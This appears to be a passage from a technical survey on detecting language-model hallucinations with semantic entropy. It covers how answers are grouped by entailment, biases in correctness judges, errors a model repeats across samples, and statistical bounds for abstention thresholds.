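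The 0.29 is also an average of probabilities over both directions, not the classifier's accuracy. The long answer should entail the short one, and if the classifier had given that direction a probability of 1 every time, the average would have been at least 0.5. Extra detail therefore can't fully explain the low score. The classifier also seems to handle bare names poorly. When Hoche and colleagues paired a correct full sentence with the short reference answer from the dataset, such as "Paris", the average was only 0.27.

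The form of the answers probably matters most. Kuhn and colleagues' prompt for TriviaQA contained ten solved examples with answers of a few words, so the model's own answers were short too. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence. Hoche and colleagues set no limit on length, and on TriviaQA semantic entropy with an entailment model had an AUROC of 0.67, 0.60 and 0.46 for three small language models, the last of which is worse than chance. When they replaced the entailment model with an encoder they had trained for the purpose, the same samples gave an AUROC above 0.8 for all three models, so the low scores were largely due to the entailment model's groupings. A figure such as 92.7% applies to short trivia answers and can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot that answers in paragraphs.

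The diagnostic test for the sentence encoder is closer to normal use. Hoche and colleagues had a language model rewrite correct answers so that only the key fact changed, for instance by replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The encoder gave these 1,000 contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. Sampled answers often look like this, because a model that sometimes answers Canberra and sometimes Sydney may well use the same wording around both. Hidden states did little better, with an average similarity of 0.87 on 491 pairs of a right and a wrong answer that shared their last four words, such as two sentences that name different actors as the Joker.

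Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The encoder gave pairs of a full sentence and a matching short reference an average score of 0.36. A threshold low enough to merge a typical such pair would also merge Darwin with Wallace. These tests used sentence-t5-large, so the numbers don't carry over to LaBSE or other encoders, but anyone who relies on a threshold such as 0.75 should try it on pairs like these first.

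Encoders still do well sometimes. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compared an entailment model with an encoder on questions about medical images, using three models that take both images and text. For LLaVA-Med, the entailment model gave semantic entropy the higher AUROC in all 16 settings. For Qwen2.5-VL on endoscopy images, each classifier gave the higher AUROC in four of the eight settings. The comparison favored the encoder, because Gautam and colleagues tuned its threshold for the highest AUROC and did not tune the entailment model.

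Hoche and colleagues conclude from mixed results like these that no ready-made classifier suits the task. Earlier work, including Farquhar and colleagues', had found that switching between ready-made classifiers made little difference, which could also mean that the choice is unimportant. Hoche and colleagues' tests support their view for answers of unrestricted length. For short answers, Kuhn and colleagues' labels suggest that an ordinary entailment model is good enough to be useful.

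### What causes false splits

Some false splits occur even when the classifier judges entailment correctly. A perfect entailment classifier would still separate the two BSkyB answers, "1998" and "1 October 1998", because the first doesn't entail the second. Farquhar and colleagues say that the distinction between the day and the year was probably irrelevant to that question, though the split would have been right in other contexts. A more accurate entailment model wouldn't prevent such false splits, because they result from defining "the same answer" as entailment in both directions.

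Pishehvar and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested semantic entropy as a signal for passing questions from a small model to a larger one. When they asked for the capital of Australia, nearly all the samples named Canberra, but several added false details, including the wrong region and made-up history and statistics. A short answer doesn't entail those details, so the entropy was near its maximum, almost as high as if every sample had named a different city.

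Whether these splits are false depends on what the system returns. If the user sees only the name of the city, the high entropy is a mistake, because nearly all the answers name the same one. If the user sees the whole answer, the invented details are confabulations, and the disagreement about them is a useful warning.

Other false splits are classifier errors. Pishehvar and colleagues at first wrapped each answer in a template with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", hoping to make short answers clearer. This lowered entailment probabilities, even for answers with nearly identical wording, and raised the entropy. They attribute this to the unfamiliar format, since MultiNLI consists of ordinary sentences. Removing the template fixed the problem.

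That seems to conflict with the advice to show the classifier the question. Kuhn and colleagues did include it, but they joined it to the answer without labels. Gautam and colleagues tested both options and recommend adding the question when answers are minimal labels such as "yes" or "polyp", and leaving it out when answers are long. Their results for semantic entropy with the entailment model don't fit this rule well. With minimal labels, adding the question lowered the AUROC in four of six cases, though never by more than 0.04. With slightly longer phrases, it raised the AUROC in four of six cases, by 0.03 to 0.06. Developers should probably test both options on their own data.

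Even in familiar formats, entailment models are sensitive to wording. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, started with sentence pairs that an entailment model had labelled correctly. They had a language model reword each hypothesis in five ways, and kept only the rewordings that the entailment model itself judged equivalent to the original. Two people checked 100 of these and found 99% equivalent. The researchers then replaced the original hypothesis with each rewording and checked whether the label changed.

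At least one of the five rewordings changed the label for an average of 12.9% of pairs on MultiNLI, which the models had trained on, and 23.7% on other datasets. DeBERTa-large was slightly better than average, at 11.5% on MultiNLI and 13.4% on SNLI. Larger versions of DeBERTa were hardly more stable on unfamiliar data. The error rate for a single comparison is lower, because each pair was tested with five rewordings. For the MultiNLI average, it must be between 2.6% and 12.9%.

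Most of these changes would cause false splits. Among MultiNLI pairs whose correct label was entailment, 13.4% changed with at least one rewording, but only 2.8% changed to contradiction. The rest became neutral, which fails a test that requires entailment in both directions.

### How one wrong link spreads

Arakelyan and colleagues' experiment also shows that entailment judgements aren't always transitive. The premise entails the original hypothesis, and the model classifies the original and the rewording as equivalent, yet it classifies the premise as not entailing the rewording. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that such conflicts can occur, but report that the equivalences usually looked clear-cut when they inspected them.

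The damage from a wrong judgement depends on the grouping procedure. Kuhn and colleagues' program compares each answer with only the first member of each group, so wrongly matching one Sydney answer with the first Canberra answer moves only that answer into the Canberra group, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.64. Gautam and colleagues link every pair of answers that entail each other, then merge all answers connected by a chain of links. One wrong link between any Sydney answer and any Canberra answer therefore merges the two groups, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.33.

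Pairing each Canberra answer with each Sydney answer gives 14 pairs. If the classifier wrongly matched 2% of such pairs, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong link would be about 25%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chance could be quite different, but a small error rate for pairs can still become a large one for groups. Gautam and colleagues add a filter that uses contradictions to keep opposite answers out of the same group.

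But chains also repair false splits. If the classifier fails to match two of the Canberra answers directly, both can still join the same group through a third. Chaining therefore suits a classifier that often splits and rarely merges, such as a typical entailment model, and is poorly suited to an encoder, whose usual error is to merge.

### Remedies for false splits

The simplest remedy is to remove the extra material before comparing answers. Pishehvar and colleagues added a step that extracts a short final answer from each sample, taking the number from a calculation and the last sentence from other text. The Canberra answers could then all match, whatever history the model had invented around them. The step can fail if the last sentence doesn't contain the answer. It also leaves the discarded text unchecked, so a system that uses extraction should either return only the short answer or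 check the other claims separately.

Asking the model for short answers in the first place has a similar effect, and the classifier then compares the same text that the user will see. This works less well when the model has to reason to reach an answer. When Pishehvar and colleagues told their models to answer arithmetic problems with just the final number, the larger model lost most of its advantage on hard problems because it could no longer write out the steps. Letting the models work through the problem and then extracting the last number avoided this.

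Another remedy is to relax the rule that each answer must entail the other. A "non-defeating" test requires mainly that neither answer contradicts the other. One version merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither direction is a contradiction. "1998" and "1 October 1998" then match, as do "Canberra" and "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory". The two mutations in the Sotorasib example still contradict each other, so they stay separate. The looser rule would also still merge answers despite many of the changes from entailment to neutral that Arakelyan and colleagues found.

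The looser rule produces more false merges. "Brain" and "central nervous system" would match, because inflammation of the brain is also inflammation of part of the central nervous system. A vague answer can also match several precise answers that conflict. Suppose a model answers "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both full dates match it and the entropy is zero. The strict rule would give three groups and an entropy of 1.10. The looser rule is therefore a reasonable choice when a false alarm is worse than a missed error, but it is risky when wrong answers do serious harm.

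Developers who use a prompted language model as the classifier can replace the entailment question. The prompt could ask whether a person who asked the original question would treat the two replies as the same answer, and give examples of how to handle dates or added details. This is closer to what the check is meant to measure, but it also relies more on the model's judgement, so it needs testing on labelled pairs as much as the other classifiers do.

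### An audit procedure

Before labelling anything, auditors should write down when two answers count as the same, including whether a year matches a full date and whether an answer with an extra claim matches one without it. The rule should follow from how people will use the system, because treating the same two answers as different can be an error in a trivia game but correct in a legal archive. Two people should label some of the answer pairs independently. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague for any classifier to follow reliably.

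The answer pairs for the audit should come from the system itself, run with the model, prompt and temperature it will use. Annotators should see the question and both answers, but not the classifier's label. They don't need to know which answer is true, so the audit also works for questions without reference answers.

It is best to take only one pair from each question. If the classifier fails to match one long answer with nine short ones, it makes nine errors with a single cause, and counting them as independent would make the audit look more precise than it is. Deliberately difficult pairs, such as a short and a long answer or two sentences that differ in one name or number, are also useful. They belong in a separate test, as in Hoche and colleagues' work, because they would distort the main sample's error rates.

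To count false splits and false merges separately, the auditors can draw one random sample from the pairs that the classifier merged and another from the pairs that it split. Suppose it merges 700 of every 1,000 pairs. Annotators check 200 merges and find 8 wrong (4%), then check 200 splits and find 30 wrong (15%). Scaled up to 1,000 pairs, the results are:

| Classifier's verdict | Same meaning | Different meaning | Total |
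|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 672 | 28 | 700 |
| Split | 45 | 255 | 300 |

The overall accuracy is 92.7%, the same as in Kuhn and colleagues' check on TriviaQA. But the classifier wrongly splits 45 of 717 equivalent pairs (6%) and wrongly merges 28 of 283 different pairs (10%). The 10% is easy to confuse with the 4% of merges that were wrong, which is a share of all merges rather than of all different pairs. The 4% helps in judging how far to trust a merge that has already happened, but the 10% is a better guide to the risk of answering when the system should abstain, because it measures how often the classifier hides real disagreement.

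The precision of these figures depends on the number of labels. For an error rate near 5%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way with 100 labels, 3 with 200, 2 with 500 and just over 1 with 1,000. Merges and splits are separate samples, so dividing 200 labels evenly between them would give each error rate the precision of 100 labels. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that 8% of 200 audited merges were clearly wrong, which is compatible with a true share from 5% to 13%.

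A sample of 200 merges and 200 splits is a sensible minimum for a first audit. It will expose an unsuitable classifier, but some estimates will be rough. In the example above, 8 wrong merges out of 200 are compatible with a true share of 2% to 8%, so the rate at which the classifier merges different answers could be about 5% to 17%. If false merges are the main worry, extra labels are more useful on merges than on splits. Finding no errors in 300 merges shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 1% are wrong.

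Comparing two classifiers takes less work than measuring the accuracy of each one separately. Both can judge the same pairs of answers, and annotators need to label only the pairs on which the classifiers disagree. When the classifiers agree on a pair, they are both right or both wrong, so that pair can't change which one is more accurate.

You can't tell from error rates on pairs how many decisions are wrong. To measure this, annotators can sort all ten answers by meaning for perhaps 100 questions, which is quicker than labelling 45 pairs for each. The auditors then calculate entropy from the human groups and from the classifier's groups, and count how often the two values fall on different sides of the threshold, counting each direction separately. If 6 of 100 decisions change, the true share is probably between 3% and 12%.

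An audit is valid only for the conditions it tested, and a small change in settings can make the classifier less accurate. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words from the source passage, and it was unclear what it would mean for two of them to agree. They labelled 100 of the classifier's judgements at that temperature and found that only 61% were correct.

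## Testing the score against real errors, including those it misses

An audit of the comparison classifier can show that it groups answers correctly, but not how well the resulting score detects errors. Researchers test that on questions with known answers. A correctness judge marks the model's main answer to each question, and researchers then measure how well the scores predict the marks, usually with AUROC.

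Accuracy after rejection is closer to what users notice. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the system declines the 20 with the highest entropy. If 15 of those answers were wrong, 65 of the remaining 80 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 81%. The result depends partly on the model's original accuracy, so it is more useful for comparing scores on the same answers than across models.

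Both measures depend on the judge's accuracy. If the judge marks a correct answer as wrong and the score flagged that answer, the false alarm counts as a detected error.

### What the judge counts as wrong

Many studies label answers as right or wrong by their word overlap with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing for gaps. It then calculates what fraction of each text this sequence makes up and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Answers above a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, count as right.

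If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. At a threshold of 0.3, it counts as wrong. The answer "the Duke of Marlborough" scores 0.75 against the reference "the Duke of Wellington", so it counts as right.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L labels with those of a prompted language model, GPT-4o mini. Three people checked 200 of Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries, including many on which the two methods disagreed. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels, compared with 74% of GPT-4o mini's. Each method caught 96% of the answers they judged wrong. Both would probably do better on an ordinary sample with fewer disputed answers.

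The choice of labels also changed which detector looked best. The table gives each score's average AUROC over three question sets. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words were under the model, and EigenScore measures how widely the samples spread in the model's hidden states.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B, word overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, model judge | Mistral 7B, word overlap | Mistral 7B, model judge |
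|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

EigenScore does better than semantic entropy when the labels come from word overlap, but worse when they come from the judge. The largest drop in a single test was for perplexity, whose AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on the Google queries. Semantic entropy changed less than most scores, but perplexity did better for Llama when the prompt included five example answers, reaching 0.784 compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy.

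A model judge also needs a clear definition of an error. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, labelled 900 answers from three small models by hand and then had seven language models judge the same answers. One prompt asked about faithfulness to the reference, which in its strict form counts any unsupported claim as a hallucination. Another asked about factual correctness, which counts only contradictions and specific false claims. The two criteria differ when a correct answer adds something true that isn't in the reference, which happens often because the references in these datasets are only a few words long.

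GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral 7B's 147 correct answers as hallucinations with the faithfulness prompt, and 40 with the correctness prompt. Valjakka and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the three answering models, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels was 0.02 to 0.31 with the faithfulness prompt and 0.62 to 0.78 with the correctness prompt. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 with each other. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, with 0.69 to 0.74 for the faithfulness prompt and 0.71 to 0.76 for the correctness prompt. A developer couldn't have predicted this difference from the judges' general ability, which is a good reason to check any judge against a small set of human labels.

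An entailment model did even worse as the judge. With the reference as premise and the answer as hypothesis, its kappa was at most 0.05, since "Canberra" doesn't entail "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory". Lee and colleagues' pseudo-labels use the answer as the premise instead. That avoids penalising correct additions, but it also accepts false ones, because an answer can entail the reference and still contain a mistake.

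### When the judge and the score make the same mistake

Labelling errors do limited damage if they are unrelated to the score. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers marked right really are right, and a share $b$ of those marked wrong really are wrong. If the mislabelled answers have typical scores for their true class, a score with a true AUROC of $A$ gets a measured AUROC of

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

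With $a = b = 0.9$, a true value of 0.80 falls to 0.74 and a true value of 0.70 falls to 0.66. The better score drops more but still ranks higher.

The order can change when the labelling errors correlate with the scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that any bias shared by the judge and the score systematically distorts AUROC. Adding more test questions doesn't average out this bias.

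Answer length is the best-documented example. When the reference is a single word, ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 marks every answer of six or more words as wrong. If all the answers in such a test were correct, the only "errors" would be the long ones, and a program that counted words would get an AUROC of 1. Many uncertainty scores also depend on length, including any that use the probability of the whole answer.

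Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores with seven kinds of correctness label, and compared the labels with human judgements of 450 answers. Simple length counts looked competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text encoders, but ranked last when model judges supplied the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* reports a more favourable result for length. Even with a model judge, the average length of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer in that experiment, so length gave some information about correctness. Different models and prompts may explain why the two studies disagree. Since counting words takes almost no computation, a new score should at least outperform length.

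Semantic entropy and the judge can also share a bias against extra detail. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in most samples, but its main answer is "Canberra, in the Australian Capital Territory". The comparison classifier may put longer answers like this in separate groups, which raises the entropy. A judge that rejects any detail not in the reference will mark the main answer wrong. The false split then looks like a successful detection, although in use it would make the system withhold a correct answer.

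False merges can disappear from the results in a similar way. Suppose 20 of a model's answers are wrong and the check flags 12. It misses five of the other eight because the classifier merged answers that differ. If the classifier also serves as the judge, it may match those five wrong answers with the reference and mark them correct. The test would then record 12 detections out of 15 errors, or 80%, when the true rate is 60%. Santilli and colleagues warn about using one model for both jobs, though they expect the effect to be modest when the judge rarely errs. A separate judge reduces the risk, but two models with similar training may make some of the same mistakes.

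### Errors that the model repeats

Good labels also let researchers study the errors that the check misses. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) drew three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They kept the questions where none of the three answers was right and divided them by whether at least two answers agreed. One model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays (the reference answer is football), but gave three different wrong answers when asked who composed *The Mission*.

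Disagreement between samples separated errors that varied between samples from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, no better than chance overall. This contrast is partly true by definition, because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore repeated the test with two other measures of variation, one based on the words in the full responses and one on text embeddings. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29.

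Overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for repeated and varying errors, weighted by how common each kind is. On TriviaQA, 77% of the wrong answers from the model LLaDA were repeated errors. The detector's AUROC was 0.51 for repeated errors and 0.96 for varying ones, which gives 0.61 overall. For another model, Dream, the figures were 0.51 and 0.88, but only 30% of its errors were repeated, so the overall AUROC comes to 0.77. The detector looks much better on Dream mainly because Dream's mistakes vary more. An AUROC measured on one model may therefore be a poor guide to how well the same check will work on another.

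Repeated errors made up 16% to 77% of wrong answers when the researchers compared answers by word overlap, and 7% to 56% when they used bidirectional entailment. Some of the difference probably comes from false splits, which make a repeated error look like a varying one. The check may then flag the error for the wrong reason. This doesn't make the check better, because a classifier that splits wrong answers over their wording will also split correct ones.

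Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, varied the prompt instead of the random seed. They gave 16 models multiple-choice questions and reordered the options or the examples, or reworded the text. On a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both got about 35% right, but the Llama 2 model's answer changed with the prompt on 61% of the questions and the Llama 3 model's on 31%. On a question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, when the researchers shuffled the options.

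Ganesh and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors detect consistency, not correctness. Their statistics support the weaker claim that detector scores reflect correctness to some extent, but less reliably than consistency. They tested four scores on three datasets, comparing averages across the 16 models. The averages differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 score-dataset pairs, and between right and wrong answers in 6. None of the four scores significantly separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where most of the errors were stable.

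In long answers, the text a model has already written can also cause repeated errors. After a false claim, the model predicts each new word from a context that includes that claim, so later claims may fit the mistake and vary little between samples. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this for four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in a run. The later false claims were also nearly four times as common. A threshold chosen to catch the first false claim will therefore miss more of the later ones, although the comparison doesn't show what share of all errors a check would miss.

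In Chakrabarti's paper, larger models generally made fewer false claims, but their accuracy fell more over the course of an answer. The paper's title is easy to misread on this point. On one benchmark, the error rate rose from 63% at the start of a response to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to about 28% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. These are relative increases of 14% and 153%.

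A better comparison classifier can't solve the problem of repeated errors. Even the encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained for the task correctly groups identical wrong answers together. Hoche and others had stated the general objection in the title of a May 2026 position paper, *Semantic Uncertainty Measures Disagreement, Not Reliability*.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect only confabulations, so missing a misconception doesn't contradict their claims. But users see every kind of error, so for someone deciding whether to release an answer, the check's value depends on what share of the model's errors vary between samples. That share differed widely among the four small models, and the same figures may not hold for much larger ones.

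### Right answers that differ

Samples can also disagree when none of them is wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, use the question "What is a date?", which could refer to a fruit, a calendar day or a romantic meeting. If ten samples divide 4, 3 and 3 among these meanings, the semantic entropy is 1.09 nats, even though every answer is acceptable. Nonsensical answers that divided the same way would get the same score. With a threshold of 1 nat, the system would abstain in both cases, and abstaining on questions like this one reduces coverage without preventing any errors.

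Ilia and Aziz's alternative is to have a classifier judge whether each sampled answer is adequate, meaning that it is a reasonable reply to some plausible reading of the question. The score is simply the share of samples that pass:

$$\text{PROBAR}(x) = \frac{\text{number of adequate samples}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

The three meanings of "date" would get 1, and the three groups of nonsense would get 0. The classifier doesn't use reference answers, so the score is available for new questions too.

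They tested this on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using ambiguous and unambiguous questions about a passage, ambiguous general-knowledge questions, and a next-word prediction task. PROBAR had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in nearly every test. The exceptions were one tie on the passage questions and the result for the 13-billion-parameter model on the general-knowledge questions. Most of the variation between samples on the general-knowledge questions was in wording, which leaves less room for improvement.

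For 50 of the ambiguous passage questions, people also grouped the samples by meaning. Semantic entropy still did worse than PROBAR, even when it used these human groups and PROBAR used an automatic classifier. The comparison classifier's mistakes therefore can't explain the result, which came from semantic entropy's assumption that a question has only one right answer.

PROBAR also did better on the unambiguous passage questions. Ilia and Aziz think this is because it can reject a wrong answer that the model repeats. But for these questions, their adequacy classifier was Mistral Nemo, a newer model than OPT. They gave it the passage, from which it could often determine whether an answer was right. Semantic entropy used only OPT's samples and an entailment model, so part of PROBAR's advantage may come from using a more capable model.

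An error in comparing two answers no longer affects the score, but an error in judging adequacy does. If the classifier makes the same mistake as the answering model, it will label all ten wrong samples adequate. Ilia and Aziz suggest using the two scores together. When entropy is high but most answers are adequate, the question may be open-ended, and the system could return an answer or ask what the user meant. If few of the answers are adequate, the high entropy suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

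### Checks that use more than one model's samples

To catch an error that a model repeats, a system needs information beyond that model's own answers, such as answers from other models. *Uncovering Confident Failures* describes a score that uses answers sampled from a small group of models of similar size. The score compares how similar the checked model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to the other models' answers. A large gap between the two is a warning that the checked model may be consistently wrong.

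One of Darshan and colleagues' examples shows how this could work. They asked for Charles Dickens's final, unfinished novel, which is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different answers, one of which was also *Bleak House*. LLaDA's answers all match each other, so their similarity is 1 and their semantic entropy would be zero. Only three of the nine pairs across the two models match, so the gap is 0.67.

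Their results also allow a rough estimate of how often a second model would help. They gave 600 questions to both models, and LLaDA repeated a wrong answer on 275. For 208 of these (76%), Dream either produced the correct answer at least once or gave three different wrong ones, so comparing the two models would have shown some disagreement. The comparison would also have raised false alarms, because Dream's answers were all wrong for 25 (11%) of the 219 questions to which LLaDA produced a correct answer. The real false-alarm rate would depend on the threshold, and could be higher because Dream also varies on questions that it sometimes gets right.

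Adding a second model makes answers harder to compare. The two models may write at different lengths and in different formats, and entailment models often treat answers with the same meaning as different for those reasons. The measured disagreement between the models would then partly reflect writing style. Asking both for short answers should help, and an audit of the comparison classifier should include pairs from different models. Even when the models agree, the answer may be wrong, since both may have learned the same misconception.

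Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside the answering model and compared their probabilities for each next word. Where the two diverged beyond a threshold, a correction shifted the answering model away from words with unusually large differences. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35% to 74%, across six models from three families. Many follow-on errors are therefore avoidable, but the stronger model has to process the text throughout. A system that can run the stronger model throughout might do better to use its answers directly.

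Some evidence of repeated errors may come from inside the answering model. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with a masked text and fill in the words over many steps. Darshan and colleagues recorded when each word of an answer became fixed and how the model's confidence changed before that point. A simple classifier using only this record from individual samples separated repeated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79, compared with 0.64 to 0.89 for varying errors.

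Combining signals worked better. For LLaDA, the researchers trained a detector on agreement between samples, the record of the filling-in steps, and features of the question and the partial answer. Its overall AUROC was 0.73 on TriviaQA, 0.75 on HotpotQA and 0.90 on PopQA, compared with 0.61, 0.61 and 0.66 for agreement alone. When allowed to wrongly flag at most 30% of correct answers, which is still a lot for many uses, the detector caught 58%, 63% and 84% of the repeated errors.

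Unlike semantic entropy, this detector needs examples of right and wrong answers for training. When the researchers trained it on two datasets and tested it on the third, its average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.75. The detector can also learn mistakes in its training labels. For instance, if a judge marked correct but detailed answers wrong, the detector could learn to treat detail as a sign of error.

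Retrieval can change the kind of errors a model makes as well as their number. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages retrieved from Wikipedia, errors became less common overall, but many that had been stable now varied with the wording of the question, because different wordings retrieved different passages. That instability is a drawback for users, but it makes the errors easier to find. To benefit, a consistency check would have to reword the question and repeat the search for each sample. If all the samples used the same misleading passage, they could easily agree on a wrong answer.

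## Setting an abstention rule with a known error rate

AUROC measures how well a score ranks answers, but a working system also needs a cut-off. Developers usually want one that keeps the false discovery rate below a target such as 5% or 10%. To find it, they need only a calibration set and a statistical bound from the 1930s, which holds however good or bad the score is.

### Bounding the error rate at one threshold

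Suppose the threshold is fixed in advance. The developers draw questions at random from the kind the system will face, run the model and the consistency check on each one, and keep the answers that the threshold accepts. People then mark those answers right or wrong. (Nobody has to label the rejected answers, which saves work when coverage is low.)

If $k$ of the $n$ accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is $k/n$. The true rate may be higher, because the sample may have been a lucky one. The binomial upper bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the largest error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

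$$U = \max\{\,p : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \le k) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of errors among $n$ independent answers, each with probability $p$ of being wrong, and $\delta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves that this is valid for any score. The accepted calibration answers are a random sample of all the answers the threshold would accept, so the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution.

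With no errors at all, the bound solves $(1-U)^n = \delta$. For 100 accepted answers this gives

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} = 0.0295$$

If 100 accepted answers contain no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate among accepted answers is at most 2.95%. At the same confidence level, showing that the rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 accepted answers with no errors, and showing that it is at most 1% takes at least 299. If 18 of 300 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 6% and the 95% upper bound is 8.8%.

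The 95% accounts for chance variation in which questions end up in the calibration set. If many teams each drew their own set and tested the same threshold, at least 95% of them would get a bound no lower than the true error rate. That rate is an average over questions, so a system with a 5% limit could be wrong on 2% of the history questions it answers and 30% of the medical ones, if medical questions are rare.

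Some systems use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed rate. It is easier to compute but much looser when errors are rare. With no errors in 100 answers, it gives an upper bound of 12.2% rather than 2.95%.

### Trying several thresholds

Developers rarely know the right threshold in advance, so they try several and keep the loosest one that passes. This favours thresholds that passed by luck. If 20 thresholds were all slightly too loose and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Real thresholds share most of their accepted answers, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

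The standard correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test uses 0.0025 instead of 0.05, so zero errors in 100 accepted answers supports an error-rate limit of 5.8% instead of 2.95%. The developers must choose the thresholds before they see any labels. This is easy for the discrete version of semantic entropy, because ten samples can form groups in only 42 size patterns, so the score has at most 42 possible values.

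Dong and Shinnou's theorem includes this correction, but their printed algorithm leaves it out. The algorithm tests every score in the calibration set as a threshold, each at the full $\delta$. A developer who copies the algorithm will get higher coverage than the theorem supports.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids dividing $\delta$ among the thresholds by fixing their order in advance. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold, tests each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. It can accept a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if it accepts the first such threshold it tests, and that test has at most a $\delta$ chance of passing.

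Kotte considers only thresholds that accept at least 20 calibration answers, but even if all 20 are correct, the lowest error limit they can support at 95% confidence is 13.9%. A search for a 10% limit that started with 20 answers would stop immediately. Consistency scores often avoid this problem because full agreement gives many questions an entropy of exactly zero, so the strictest threshold accepts all of them.

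Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) also skip the correction in *COIN*, but they describe two different rules. Their formula accepts a threshold only if every stricter threshold also passes, much like Kotte's search. In their description of the implementation, they take the loosest threshold that passes. They justify this second rule on the grounds that the error rate almost always rises as the threshold loosens, but the rule still needs a correction.

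Wang and colleagues' results contain a hint of the problem. On multiple-choice questions with the model Vicuna-13B and a target of 25%, the Hoeffding version kept 92% of the correct answers and the binomial version 79%. The binomial bound is tighter and so always accepts at least as many answers, but its version scored lower because they counted a trial as zero whenever the error rate on the test questions exceeded the target. If both versions ran on the same splits of the data, the binomial version must have exceeded the target in at least 13% of trials. Small test sets can cause some of this by chance, but the missing correction may have contributed.

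### False discovery rate by entailment

The bound counts wrong answers, so its meaning depends on what the annotators count as wrong. Lee and colleagues define this by entailment, with the generated answer $G(x)$ as the premise and the reference answer $y$ as the hypothesis:

$$\text{FDR-E} = P\big(G(x) \text{ does not entail } y \;\big|\; \text{the system answers}\big)$$

An answer may therefore add to the reference, but it must contain everything the reference states. The researchers rewrote the references as full sentences and hand-labelled 4,595 pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7,374 for Alpaca-7B, a small open model.

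Their supervised algorithm adapts a method that Geifman and El-Yaniv designed for classifiers. It sorts the calibration answers by score and tests the threshold in the middle. If the binomial bound is within the target, the search moves to a looser threshold, and if not, to a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes 12 steps for GPT-3.5's 3,676 calibration answers, and the algorithm divides $\delta$ by 12.

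To see what entailment labels add, Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of search with exact-match labels, which count an answer as right only if it is identical to the reference. The target was an error rate of at most 25%, with 98% confidence. Over 100 random splits of the GPT-3.5 data, the search found a threshold that met the target every time with entailment labels and never with exact-match labels.

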